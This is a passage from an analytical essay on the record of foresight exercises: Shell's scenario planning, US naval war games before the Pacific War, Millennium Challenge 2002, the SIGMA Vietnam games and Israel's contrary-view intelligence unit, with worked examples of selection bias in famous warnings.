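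In 2005, the Shell economists admitted that the planners had also missed or underestimated China's rise, the backlash against globalisation and the new scale of terrorism. In a 2013 video on Shell's website, Napier Collyns, Wack's former colleague, says of the boom in shale oil and gas that ten or fifteen years earlier "we weren't really thinking" of such methods. Missing the shale boom is harder to excuse than missing a virus, because finding oil and gas is Shell's business.

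Shell's planners usually updated their scenarios after a surprise had happened. They took account of the 1999 protests against globalisation in their 2001 scenarios, of the September 11 attacks and the Enron scandal in 2005, and of the pandemic in 2021. These updates were sensible, but the planners had learned of the dangers from the events themselves.

### What "not predictions" excuses

Asked about the pandemic, a Shell spokesman told Hiar that scenarios "are not meant to be predictions". That is a good answer to complaints that a price was wrong, an event came late or a scenario never happened, but a poor one to the complaint that an event was missing altogether. Shell says on its website that scenarios encourage leaders to consider events that may be only remote possibilities. If that is their purpose, the planners need to consider a collapse in demand even if they don't think it likely.

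No set of scenarios can include everything, so one omission proves little. An omission matters more when the development was important to the company and others had already foreseen it, as with carbon dioxide.

Roland Kupers, a former Shell executive who spoke to Hiar, thinks it hardly matters whether the team foresaw the virus, because scenarios "exercise the muscle" that executives need for dealing with unexpected events. He may be right that scenarios prepare executives for surprises, but that gives no reason to expect scenarios to reveal the next one.

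### Why the record has no success rate

| Event | Dated evidence | How specific | What Shell did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian revolution, 1979 | Scenario book, June 1978 | Two countries, five-year period | No known action beforehand |
| Sale of surplus oil, 1981 | None found | Unknown | Sale unconfirmed |
| Oil price collapse, 1985–86 | Scenarios of 1982 and 1984 | Price and years close, cause doubtful | Dropped a refinery expansion in 1981, by Jefferson's account |
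| Soviet collapse, 1991 | Scenario of 1982 | Gradual opening of Eastern Europe | Opened refineries there, dates not given |
| Climate change | British scenario book, October 1986 | Summary of current science | Further studies and scenarios |
| Brent Spar and Nigeria, 1995 | Planning paper, July 1979 | Protest in general | Unclear |
| Record oil price and recession, 2008 | None found | Unknown | Wrote a private scenario on the recession |
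| Pandemic, 2020 | Undated risk matrix | Pandemic named, economic effects unclear | Unclear |

This table can't be used to calculate Shell's success rate, since its eight events are included because Shell boasted about catching them or somebody criticised it for missing them. Calculating the rate would require a full list of the planners' warnings, including the false alarms, and a separate list of the events that later surprised the company.

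The surviving documents aren't enough to list what Shell's later scenarios caught or what they missed. Former members of the scenario team donated the archive, and Shell keeps some scenarios private and edits others before publishing them. In an internal report, Shell (1998) said its new scenarios focused on strategic questions "currently facing the Group". In the public version, Shell (1999) changed this to questions facing "multinational corporations like Shell". This small change shows that outsiders do not always read the same text as Shell's managers.

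Selective survival of documents can greatly distort the record. Suppose the planners gave 100 warnings and 20 came true. If records survive for 90% of the correct warnings but only 30% of the wrong ones, a historian will find 18 correct warnings and 24 wrong ones, an apparent success rate of 43%. If records survive for only 10% of the wrong ones, the apparent rate rises to 69%. The true rate is 20% in both cases. Nobody knows the real survival rates for Shell's warnings, so the bias can't be corrected. Gaps in the record can also make the planners look worse than they were, as the missing greenhouse report shows.

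A fairer test may be possible for the 1970s, because Jefferson has kept a collection of that decade's scenario booklets. Researchers could list every warning in them, including forgotten ones, before checking which came true.

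## The war games before the Pacific War

Historians have better records of the war games that American naval officers played between the world wars as students at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. Their usual opponent in the games was Japan. *The Blue Sword* (Vlahos, 1980) lists the games played there from 1919 to 1941. Some of the files have disappeared, but many survive from games that had no later effect. One student, Chester Nimitz of the class of 1923, later commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the war against Japan.

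### Nimitz's claim

In *An Address to Naval War College*, a talk given in Newport on 10 October 1960, Nimitz said that so many people had acted out the war with Japan in the college's game rooms, and in so many ways, that nothing in it came as a surprise. The only exception he named was the kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed their planes into ships.

Nimitz was speaking 15 years after the war, so hindsight bias could have affected his memory, and Sea History (2020) suggests that he was playing to his audience. In the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a discussion among three specialists, Jon Scott Logel of the War College says that the quotation became a myth in 1962, after the college and Nimitz exchanged letters about it. A 2026 Hoover Institution essay also calls the remark part of a myth, in which the college won the Pacific war simply by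 doing its job well. The essay does credit the games with great influence, mainly because they educated the officers who later planned and fought the war.

According to Logel, Nimitz told graduating students in early December 1941, a few days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, that the college had taught them to think about problems in a similar way, act independently and carry out a general plan. In a 1965 letter to Charles L. Melson, then the college's president, he credited the college with whatever success he'd had in strategy and tactics. Both statements are about preparation, and neither implies, as his 1960 remark does, that the players had foreseen nearly everything.

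### How the games worked

*Winning a future war* (Friedman, 2017) gives the fullest account of the games. Norman Friedman, a naval historian, studied all the surviving games of the senior course for the book. The US Navy commissioned and published it.

A student first wrote an "Estimate of the Situation", listing what the enemy could do before he listed his own options. This order discouraged wishful thinking. The American side was called Blue, and its opponent was usually Orange (Japan) or Red (Britain). The college rotated students between the sides. Each student typically played at least eight games, most of them no longer than a few days. The year ended with a month-long "big game" that usually followed the current plan for war with Japan.

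Instructors acted as umpires and worked from a rule book of 100 pages or more. They measured damage in hits from a 14-inch gun. Each ship could survive a certain number of these hits, and a hit from any other weapon counted as some proportion of one. Each move covered three minutes of battle, and Logel says that in the 1930s the umpires could need 57 minutes to work out its results. At that rate, an hour of fighting would have taken them 19 hours. In some games, they hid the enemy's ships behind screens, then lifted the screens and timed how quickly players made a decision.

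These rules were precise, but the information behind them was sometimes wrong. The staff overrated the gun that armed most of Britain's large warships. William Sims, the college's president after the First World War, used their figures to argue publicly that the Washington naval treaty of 1922 had left the British fleet superior. With a realistic figure for the gun, the American battle line was stronger.

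Friedman found no attempt to make Orange, the Japanese side, fight the way Japan's navy did. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, an article on a maritime security website, says instead that Nimitz's classmates mimicked Japanese naval doctrine. In Friedman's account, American officers played Orange as they would have fought in Japan's position. They also didn't have complete freedom over strategy, because they began from an estimate that the staff had approved.

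### The plan to relieve the Philippines

Until 1933, the American plan was for the fleet to steam from Hawaii to the Philippines as fast as possible, defeat the Japanese fleet and blockade Japan. Officers called it the "through ticket to Manila".

On the way, the fleet had to pass islands that Japan governed, where submarines, torpedo craft and aircraft could attack it. Officers believed the strength of a battleship fleet grew with the square of its numbers. Naval treaties allowed the United States five battleships for every three of Japan's. By that rule, 15 American battleships would have an advantage of 225 to 81, or about 2.8 to 1, over 9 Japanese ones. If the Japanese put three American battleships out of action during the voyage, the advantage would fall to 144 to 81, or about 1.8 to 1, and if they put six out of action, it would disappear.

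In the big game of 1933, Orange, the Japanese side, overran Manila before the Blue fleet could arrive and attacked the fleet repeatedly on its way to a bay in the southern Philippines. Blue still had the stronger fleet after the main battle, but torpedoes had damaged most of its battleships, which stayed afloat only because their crews kept pumping out water. The bay had no dry dock, whereas Orange's damaged ships could go home to Japan for repairs. Even Manila had only one floating dock, built for the battleships of 1907, and battleships had since doubled in size.

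Captain Wilbur van Auken, who ran the college's research department, pointed out that the American ships would settle on the bottom once the pumping stopped. Japan would repair its own fleet and end up as strong as if it had won the battle.

Logel says that van Auken's report compared the 1933 game with those of the previous five or six years, using a large table of each year's forces, route, scouting and losses. Blue usually beat Orange, so anyone who looked only at who won would have missed the problem. The opponents' torpedoes mattered, but van Auken found the problem by studying the records and asking what would happen to the damaged ships after the game stopped.

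Several people already knew parts of it. Van Auken himself had written in 1931, after a game against Britain, that the United States lacked the ships and repair bases for a war with Japan. Koch (1933), in *Blue Orange Study*, a secret college paper dated 31 March, made much of the same case from lists of ships and bases. The navy was short of modern cruisers, and about half of its 251 destroyers were out of commission. Captain Koch expected the fleet to lose many of its lighter ships while protecting the supply vessels, and then to arrive without a base that was secure or could repair the remaining ships. He warned that Japan might destroy the whole fleet.

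Koch's paper shows that an officer could explain the problem without playing the game again, though it isn't an independent discovery, since Koch may well have drawn on earlier games and van Auken added comments. According to Friedman, an army officer also said that the army had long known Manila would fall too soon. Navy codebreakers had learned from a Japanese exercise that Japan knew the American plan and had a good answer to it, but the navy kept the plan.

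The missing dry docks were no secret, but the game connected them to the damage that battleships would suffer on the way across the Pacific. Van Auken's account went to the chief of naval operations, the navy's senior officer. Admiral William Standley, who took over that post in 1933, ordered a slower advance in which the Americans would seize bases as they went.

When the college then tested the implications of this in a 1934 game, the fleet could not hold its temporary base in the Philippines while protecting its supply convoy. Hubbard's *Advanced Base Problems* describes exercises from 1933 to 1939 in which the college and the Marine Corps Schools studied how to capture and defend bases across the Pacific. The navy advanced towards Japan in roughly this way from 1943 to 1945.

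### Whether gaming changed the navy

Friedman argues that gaming made an "enormous, and perhaps decisive" contribution to the navy's transformation between the wars. His best evidence, besides the new plan, concerns aircraft carriers. In one big game against Britain, Blue started with seven carriers and 798 aircraft. By the end, three carriers had sunk, two had lost the use of their flight decks, one had underwater damage and one was intact.

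Officers learned from games like this to expect heavy losses of pilots and flight decks. The navy set up programmes to train pilots in large numbers and wanted flight decks that crews could repair quickly. Joseph Reeves, a graduate of the college, also worked out how to operate more aircraft from each carrier. At the Battle of Midway in June 1942, three American carriers operated as many planes as four Japanese ones.

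The evidence is strongest for the change of plan, because documents connect the game, van Auken's report and the admiral who acted on it. For the other effects, Friedman relies heavily on comparing the American navy with the British and Japanese navies, which gamed differently and planned less well for air warfare. These navies also had different budgets, industries and enemies, so gaming can't explain the whole difference. By the time the United States entered the war, all but one of its admirals had attended the college, which makes the college's influence plausible but leaves almost nobody to compare the graduates with.

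The navy did not always accept what the college had learned. In 1934 it moved the college into its school system, and the college lost much of its influence. The building programme of 1939–40 favoured battleships over carriers until the approach of war and pressure from President Franklin Roosevelt changed it.

Some of the college's advice was also doubtful. In 1931, it strongly recommended a cruiser with a small flight deck, which had done well in games as a scout, but the navy never built the ship. Reeves, by then commander of the fleet, replied in 1934 that planes could not operate safely from a 200-foot deck, pointing to the many crashes on carriers with much longer decks.

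The two Hoover essays disagree about how the games affected the navy. The one that criticises the Nimitz myth emphasises education over direct changes to particular decisions, while Friedman's says van Auken's comments caused the navy to revise its plan. Friedman has the better case on the plan. On most other matters, the documents don't show what the navy would have done without the games, so education is the safer explanation.

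### What the players missed

Orange players often attacked with torpedoes at night, as Japan's navy later did in the war. The players foresaw the tactic but didn't understand how hard it would be to fight back. The US Navy seldom practised night fighting because it feared fatal accidents, and the games' rules didn't capture the confusion of a night battle. Japan's navy did practise it, and won at night off Savo Island in 1942.

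The Americans also didn't know how good Japan's torpedoes were. When asked whether heavy cruisers should carry torpedoes, the college advised against it because, according to statistics from its games, most torpedoes were still on board when a cruiser sank. This finding probably depended on the torpedo range assumed in the rules.

The largest omission was a submarine campaign against Japan's merchant ships. The Center for Naval Analyses' *Defense Against Kamikaze Attacks in World War II* (1971) lists oil and other vital resources among Japan's losses to submarines. Planners assumed that Britain and other colonial powers in Asia would be neutral, so submarines would have to avoid sinking their ships. In a few small games, submarines that obeyed such limits did not last long. In the real war, Japan attacked the European colonies too, and Britain fought on the American side. In 1931, Van Auken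 had proposed planning for a war fought alongside Britain, when American opinion was firmly against such an alliance.

In one game of the 1930s, a player sent a carrier to attack Tokyo. The umpires had no way to judge how the raid would affect Japan's leaders, so its only effect in the game was that he could not use the carrier elsewhere. In April 1942, bombers from an American carrier did attack Tokyo. The player had thought of the right move, but the game left out its most important effect, which was to contribute to Japan's disastrous decision to attack Midway.

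The games left out politics more generally. Planners assumed that Japan would accept reasonable terms once a blockade had crippled it, and Friedman found no sign that anyone imagined a fight to the death or an unconditional surrender. Nimitz's list of exceptions was much too short, because it left out both the politics and the atomic bomb, which no game played before 1941 could have prepared officers for.

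Even the kamikaze attacks grew out of conditions the players knew something about. The first came on 25 October 1944, after Japan had lost many of its trained pilots and carriers. Players in Newport had seen how quickly a naval war used up pilots, and their briefings described the Japanese as fanatically brave. But in a game that lasted a month, they had little reason to ask what Japan would do in the third year of a war, when it still had planes but few skilled pilots.

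### The rehearsed attack on Pearl Harbor

The navy also held exercises with real ships, called fleet problems. According to *Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941* (Cox, 2021), American carriers staged mock attacks on Pearl Harbor in at least four major fleet problems during the 1920s and 1930s, and surprised the defenders every time. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet there in 1941, knew that the base was vulnerable. About two weeks before the Japanese attack, he ordered an exercise in which the carrier *Lexington* was to launch a practice strike from 200 miles north of the island, the same direction from which the Japanese carriers later attacked. Officials in Washington cut the exercise short because they feared provoking Japan.

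The people responsible for defending Pearl Harbor had therefore seriously considered an attack, but they didn't know when it would come and were wrong about its size and weapons. Kimmel worried more about bombs than torpedoes, because no American knew that torpedoes dropped from planes could work in such shallow water. The Japanese had solved that problem only in late October. He also expected Japan to operate its carriers one at a time, as his own navy did. Japan used six together, which it had never done, even in practice.

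Kimmel knew about the danger but lacked the means to deal with it. He asked for more patrol planes and stronger air defences and got very little. The island had 69 long-range naval patrol planes, but too few trained crews and spare parts to search in all directions. The official commission of 1942 thought he should at least have searched in the most dangerous direction. Cox, then director of the navy's history office, defends Kimmel, arguing that bad weather would probably have hidden the Japanese anyway. He also notes that no warning Kimmel received from Washington named Pearl Harbor as a target.

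The perfect record of the practice attacks may also be less informative than it looks. In the Hoover Institution discussion, Friedman recalls an officer telling him that organisers must design an exercise at sea so that everyone gets to take part, because they can't spend a fortune on ships that never find each other. Such an exercise can show what an attack would do if the attackers reached their target, but it provides little evidence of how likely they are to get there.

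### Japan's Midway game

Japan's navy held its own war game before attacking Midway. In the usual account, an umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk two Japanese carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, reduced the number of hits so that only one sank, and that carrier then reappeared in the next part of the game. In the real battle, the Americans sank four Japanese carriers.

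The story usually comes from a book that two Japanese naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, published in the 1950s. Okumiya was the umpire in their account, so he was in a position to know, but he wrote after the defeat had made his ruling look prophetic. Without a record from the time, the reversal is plausible but unconfirmed.

A more general criticism of the game doesn't depend on this story. Friedman says the Japanese played through their own operation and then asked whether anything could go wrong, while in Newport the other side was free to make things go wrong. CIMSEC says in the second part of its article that Japan's games between the wars took on a "deterministic quality".

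If Ugaki did overrule the umpire, he may have wanted to keep the carriers available to rehearse later operations, which the game also covered. That would have done little harm if his staff had also studied how the carriers were sunk in the game.

American umpires might not have sunk the carriers either. Their rules made ships lose strength gradually and ignored lucky hits. Friedman thinks that under these rules, the single bomb hits at Midway would have wrecked the flight decks but left the ships afloat. The American rules were wrong here too, but they applied to both sides, and the staff revised them every year. Nobody can correct a commander's private decision this way unless someone writes it down.

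### What repetition and opponents added

Repeating a game helps reveal problems that appear only some of the time. Suppose crippling damage to the fleet turns up in 40% of games. A single game would miss it 60% of the time, but six independent games would all miss it about 5% of the time (0.6^6). The Newport games weren't fully independent, because the players had similar training and used much the same rules, so the real benefit was smaller. Repetition also couldn't correct mistakes that every game shared. If every game used the wrong figures for Japanese torpedoes, playing sixty games would only have made officers more confident in those figures.

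Independent opponents helped because they had no reason to make the American plan work. Blue wanted one decisive battle between battleships, but Orange kept attacking its fleet with submarines and aircraft on the way. Friedman thinks the players anticipated many of Japan's tactics because these followed more from its situation than from its military culture, so a capable American in the same position would often choose them too. The players were much worse at anticipating Japan's choices when these depended on a weapon the Americans didn't know about, or on something they wouldn't have done themselves.

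## Military red teams and games whose findings were rejected

Van Auken's report changed the American war plan because an admiral with the power to change the plan accepted it. Other exercises have produced results that the people in charge did not want. Those results may not have been new, and the people in charge may have had better reasons for rejecting them than people usually assume. The usual story is that the exercise found the truth and the people in charge suppressed it.

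### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together, held an exercise called Millennium Challenge. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls it the largest joint experiment the country had ever conducted. More than 13,500 service members took part, alongside computer-simulated forces. The exercise cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024).

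The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars in weeks rather than months. The concept depended on knowing the enemy extremely well. Blue, again the American side, had a new intelligence tool, operational net assessment, which treated the enemy's politics, economy and forces as one system and was meant to predict how the enemy would react to each American move. The game was set in 2007, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played Red, a rogue commander in a Gulf country.

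In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) explains why he struck first. Blue, the American side, had sent demands that expired on 27 July, had rebuffed two attempts to open talks, and was moving a second group of amphibious ships into the Gulf. On 26 July, he rehearsed his attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and Blue did not react. He sent sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields signalled to pilots with flashing lights, so Blue had little to intercept. He then attacked the fleet from the air and sea and with missiles, almost simultaneously.

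The National Security Archive reports that the battle group lost in ten minutes, and later accounts usually put the number of ships sunk at 16. The Archive presents the exercise as a warning about low-tech warfare, but that description fits Van Riper's signalling better than his weapons. He writes that his small boats, fishing vessels and captured freighters had minimal effects. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) also describes him as defeating a futuristic force with conventional forces.

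A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the damage and listed major warships and amphibious ships among the losses. The exercise's control group ruled instead that Blue had lost four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper says the group worked backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue.

### The restrictions that followed

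The later restrictions did more damage to the experiment than restoring the ships, which is the most famous part of the story. On 29 July, the exercise director began giving orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. The control group had Red's air defence units switch on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to switch off any that survived. The director also refused to let Red use chemical weapons, which were central to its strategy.

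In August, the control group had Red's troops surrender two of four disputed islands because Blue could not gather enough forces to attack all four. Blue also wanted to kill the Red commander but could not find him in the simulation, so the organisers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August. The war was set in 2007, but Blue fired 117 interceptors of a type whose first 50 were not due until 2008.

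Van Riper assessed the restrictions one by one and rated several as minor, including unrealistic news coverage and confusing changes to the rules for fighting at night. His main conclusion was that, from 29 July, Blue no longer faced an enemy who could win, so Blue's later successes were not evidence that the new concepts worked.

### The organisers' reply

General William Kernan, who led the command, and Major General Dean Cash, who directed its experiments, responded to the criticism at a press briefing that September. In Kernan and Cash (2002), *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, Kernan says he brought in Van Riper because he was controversial, and accepts that much of the criticism was valid from Van Riper's point of view. But Kernan had real troops to exercise and little time, since the large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours.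 If Red had contaminated a landing zone in a real war, Blue would have waited or landed elsewhere, but it could do neither in the exercise.

This is a good reason to restore the ships. Thousands of troops had gathered to practise landings, and Congress had told the command to combine live forces with simulation. Ending the exercise in the first week would have wasted most of the money. This is a much weaker reason to script the enemy's defeat and then assess whether the concepts had caused it. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance, but the messages Van Riper quotes show the control group arranging particular results.

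The organisers also argued that the attack had been too easy, for two reasons:

- The real ships had to stay in training lanes near the American coast. The computer moved their simulated counterparts to match, so the fleet sat close to the enemy's shore, when the navy would have preferred to fight from over the horizon.
- The simulated ships' automatic defences had started shooting at civilian traffic, so the staff switched them off.

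Van Riper's report addresses part of this. The naval expert learned that the model had also stopped some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles, so he removed every hit by an air-launched missile and recounted. Only one more ship survived, the cruiser *Antietam*. This correction was generous to Blue, since real defences would have missed some of them, but it did not account for the fleet's position or for missiles launched from land and sea.

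The simulated losses are therefore a poor estimate of what a real attack would have done. The organisers had also handicapped Red by forbidding it to attack ships on their way to the Gulf, which makes the estimate worse. Kernan pointed out that a simulation, unlike an exercise with live troops, can be stopped and repeated. Repeating the first attack with the ships further out, and again with their defences on, would have shown how much each flaw mattered.

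### What Millennium Challenge discovered

The possibility of the attack was not new, even to Blue. Van Riper quotes an intelligence assessment, dated 15 July, that Red's training was consistent with a simultaneous strike by surface- and air-launched weapons on a valuable American unit. Cash said he had known the attack was coming because he could see both sides, and had watched Blue's staff fail to anticipate it. Blue's commander did sense it, from talking with other commanders.

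The game therefore produced a finding about the new intelligence tool. Cash said that operational net assessment, which was supposed to let the staff "see all, know all", had failed. This finding doesn't depend much on how many ships sank, because an attack that the fleet's defences stopped would have surprised the staff just as much.

Kernan considered two of the experiment's four main concepts ready to go forward. He held back operational net assessment and effects-based operations (the use of political and economic pressure alongside force), the two Van Riper had criticised most. Kernan still expected effects-based operations to become American doctrine and mostly blamed immature tools, so it is hard to tell how much Van Riper influenced him.

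The greater loss was probably the further weaknesses that a free opponent might have found in the remaining two weeks. The organisers could have recorded each one before resetting the simulation. Outsiders also had to wait a long time to judge the dispute. Kernan said in 2002 that much of Van Riper's secret report could be released. A researcher requested it in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it in 2024.

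### The SIGMA games

SIGMA was a series of games about South-East Asia that the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran from 1962 to 1967. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, find that the games repeatedly ended in a long and costly war that American bombing could not win. Red's players in 1962 explained that they had aimed to win even if it took years, while Blue seemed to aim only at not losing. Interference during play cannot explain why the games' findings were rejected.

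The most relevant games took place in 1964, while President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were debating whether to bomb North Vietnam. Walt Rostow, a State Department official, had promoted the idea that bombing would make the North stop supporting the insurgents in the South to protect its new industries. The catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) describes a game with three teams of about 15 people, held from 6 to 9 April. The players were mostly officers from lieutenant colonel to brigadier general and civilians of similar rank.

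Blue bombed the North, and the North responded by sending more troops south. By the end, Blue could either expand the war, at the risk of bringing in China, or begin to withdraw and lose credibility. Harold Ford, a CIA officer who took part in the game, writes in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, attended the final critique and furiously charged that the game had been rigged.

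The second game, in September, had much more senior players, including LeMay, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, and Joint Chiefs chairman Earle Wheeler. It also ended in stalemate.

### Whether SIGMA found anything new

In March 1964, a few weeks before the first of these games, officials under Robert Johnson of the State Department spent about two weeks studying Rostow's plan. They concluded that North Vietnam cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about its factories, that it would respond to escalation by escalating, and that the United States would find it hard to back out. Ordinary analysis had therefore reached almost the same conclusions as the April game before the game was played.

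The game was not really independent confirmation either. Its umpires decided the effects of each move by judgement, without fixed rules. Ford writes in another work, a history published by the CIA, that intelligence officers were well represented on all three teams, including the one that controlled the game. Many of them already doubted that bombing would work. LeMay may have been wrong about Vietnam, but he had a point about the method, because a team that believes bombing will fail will probably rule that it fails.

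Two of the CIA's players, one of them Ford, thought the game had been too optimistic. They told the agency's director, John McCone, in a memo that it had seriously underestimated opposition from the American public, Congress and other countries. They also thought the insurgents drew most of their strength from the South, so even cutting off the North's help would not guarantee victory. Ford knew of no reaction to the memo.

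Admirers of SIGMA often cite its accuracy about dates, but this is weak evidence of foresight because the game's players were also making the plans. In the September game, the player acting as president sent Marines to Vietnam on 26 February 1965, ten days before Johnson did so on 8 March. At a White House meeting on 7 September 1964, officials agreed that air attacks on the North would probably have to begin early in the new year. A player who knew this could choose roughly the right month without any foresight. Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's programme on war games, warned at a 2024 event that predicting the future accurately is not what makes a game good.

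### Why SIGMA changed so little

George Ball, the under secretary of state, did use the result when he asked his superior, Dean Rusk, why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. The question apparently went unanswered. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the games' results got past the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to the president.

They also say the games made McCone, among others, less confident about bombing, but the CIA history suggests otherwise. In late May 1964, the month after the first game, McCone argued that air attacks could be more decisive than ground troops, and possibly conclusive. He attended only one session of the second game because, according to an assistant, he "hated all war games".

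The Joint Staff ran the SIGMA games but was badly placed to press the findings. *Chairmen in Crisis* (Poole and Andrade, 2013) describes how Johnson largely excluded the Joint Chiefs from decisions on Vietnam in 1964. He settled much of his policy at Tuesday lunches, to which he did not regularly invite their chairman until late 1967. The chiefs were not trying to press SIGMA's findings anyway. On 14 April, five days after the first game ended, LeMay and the head of the Marines called for expanding the war immediately. In June, the chiefs, except for their chairman, recommended destroying the North's will and ability to support the insurgents.

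The warning's format probably mattered little, because the same warning also failed when it came as ordinary analysis. In November 1964, intelligence officers on another official working group judged that bombing would probably not work. Rusk, McNamara and the group's chairman did not mention these doubts when they briefed Johnson on 19 November, and the final report did not include them.

Intelligence officers had not been consistent, however. In October, a formal estimate had predicted that gradually increasing air attacks would probably lead the North to suspend its military attacks in the South for a time. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed and turned out to be right. Overall, the material officials could read that year supported the pessimists more than the optimists.

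Johnson had his own doubts about bombing. On 30 December, he cabled his ambassador in Saigon that he had "never felt that this war will be won from the air", and he concluded that the war needed more American troops on the ground. SIGMA might therefore have confirmed what he already believed about bombing without changing his decision to fight. The choice in the games was between a larger war and a humiliating retreat, and he considered the retreat worse.

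### Israel's contrary-view unit

Before the war of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed senior intelligence officers for holding to this view despite growing evidence against it. Military intelligence then created a small, permanent review department, which is harder to forget than a single game. Its officers argue against the prevailing assessment, and Israelis often call it *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite seems likely".

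In theory, the department has much of what SIGMA lacked. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division of military intelligence, wrote in 2007 that the department had experienced officers whom analysts respected. Its papers went directly to the head of military intelligence and to the main decision-makers.

Hamas nevertheless surprised Israel on 7 October 2023. The army's inquiry, summarised publicly in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had long believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a major war. Here too, the idea was known beforehand. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for the attack more than a year earlier, and that officials had judged it too ambitious for Hamas to carry out. In July 2023, an analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel responsible for Gaza did not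 think the exercise showed that Hamas could carry it out.

These accounts contain much more information about the analyst than about the review department. The department may have argued in writing that Hamas could carry out the plan, in which case its superiors failed to respond, or it may have accepted the common view and failed at the task Israel created it to do. Its papers from 2022 and 2023 would be the best evidence. Until historians can read them, we can say that having such a department is not enough to prevent surprise, but not why it wasn't enough in October 2023.

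### The problem with compulsory dissent

Officers whose job is to disagree will usually be wrong, because most assessments are right. Suppose 5% of a service's assessments are wrong. If the officers object to every assessment, 95% of their objections are mistaken. An objection then gives the head of intelligence no information, because the chance that the assessment is wrong is still 5%.

Now suppose the officers object only when the evidence persuades them, and that they object to 60% of the wrong assessments and 10% of the right ones. After an objection, the chance that the assessment is wrong is

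(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 24%.

That is nearly five times as high as before, and high enough to justify precautions against an invasion. But about three in four objections would still be false alarms, and a busy commander who remembers them may stop reading the objections, much as Israeli officers had stopped worrying about Egypt by October 1973.

Compulsory dissent can still be useful if readers judge the argument itself and give no weight to the fact that someone dissented. An officer told to argue that Hamas can invade might notice that the border defences depend on a few cameras and remote-controlled guns. An engineer can check that weakness whether or not the officer believes the argument.

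### What made people listen

These cases are too few to support a general law, but they do help to test some common advice about red teams.

**Independence.** Van Riper had retired, so he did not have to worry about promotion, and he criticised the exercise freely. But Cash's directorate had developed the concepts, designed the experiment and was now helping to judge it. An independent opponent is of limited use when the sponsor of an idea also decides what the opponent's moves achieve. Cash himself distinguished an opposing force, which fights Blue in an exercise, from a red team, which should attack a concept from the day someone begins writing it. By that standard, Van Riper, the best-known critic of Millennium Challenge, joined rather late.

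**Access to decision-makers.** Having senior officials play in person, as advisers often recommend, does not always persuade them. Bundy and LeMay played in SIGMA's second game and were unconvinced. Schneider and Ganz report that both men, and McNamara, dismissed the games as useless or biased. Access gets a finding heard, which Van Auken needed and the analyst in Israel apparently lacked, but it does little for a finding that its audience has already rejected.

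**Freedom to win.** Red could win in SIGMA and, for a few days, in Millennium Challenge, and both times it produced the game's most informative result. This freedom matters more for discovering surprises than for influencing decisions. It may even reduce a game's influence, because a sponsor who loses has a reason to attack the rules. Organisers can protect the result by agreeing beforehand which flaws would invalidate it, and by recording it before they restore any lost forces.

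**Having an acceptable alternative** seems to have mattered at least as much as the other factors. The navy could act on van Auken's finding without giving up its plan to fight Japan. Kernan could delay two concepts and keep the rest. SIGMA implied that the United States might have to accept defeat in Vietnam, and no one in the game had found a way to do that that Johnson would accept. Shell's managers, too, resisted slowing refinery expansion during a boom.

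### Famous warnings are a selected sample

All of these cases are famous because something went wrong or because someone complained in public. Suppose 100 exercises produce alarming results, of which 20 are correct, and superiors act on half of the correct warnings and half of the incorrect ones. They ignore the other 50, of which 10 are correct. Journalists and historians write about those 10. Almost nobody writes about the 40 ignored warnings that came to nothing, or about the 10 disasters that were prevented. A reader who knows only the famous cases will think ignored warnings are always right, although 80% of them were wrong in this example.

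Even superiors with excellent judgement would ignore some correct warnings, and some of those failures would become famous. If they received 100 warnings, 20 of them correct, and acted on 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, they would ignore 68. Only four of those 68, about 6%, would be correct, but a history that covered only those four could still give the impression that leaders refuse to listen.

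Later events also change what people think a warning was about. Van Riper's main success in Millennium Challenge was a missile and air attack on a fleet. The National Security Archive quotes a claim that the exercise foreshadowed the challenges of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but Iraq sank no American fleet, and the Americans' worst difficulties there came from an insurgency after the invasion. If Iran had attacked American ships in the Gulf that year, people would probably have praised the exercise for foreseeing that, with better reason.

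## Experiments and company studies of scenario planning

Unlike the histories of Shell and the war games, experiments can count dull results as well as dramatic ones, because researchers recruit participants before anyone knows how the exercise will turn out. Psychologists and management scholars have run a few such experiments since the 1980s. Most measured how people judge probabilities or how confident they feel, and hardly any tested whether people had found a problem they didn't know about.

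### Detailed stories and inflated probabilities

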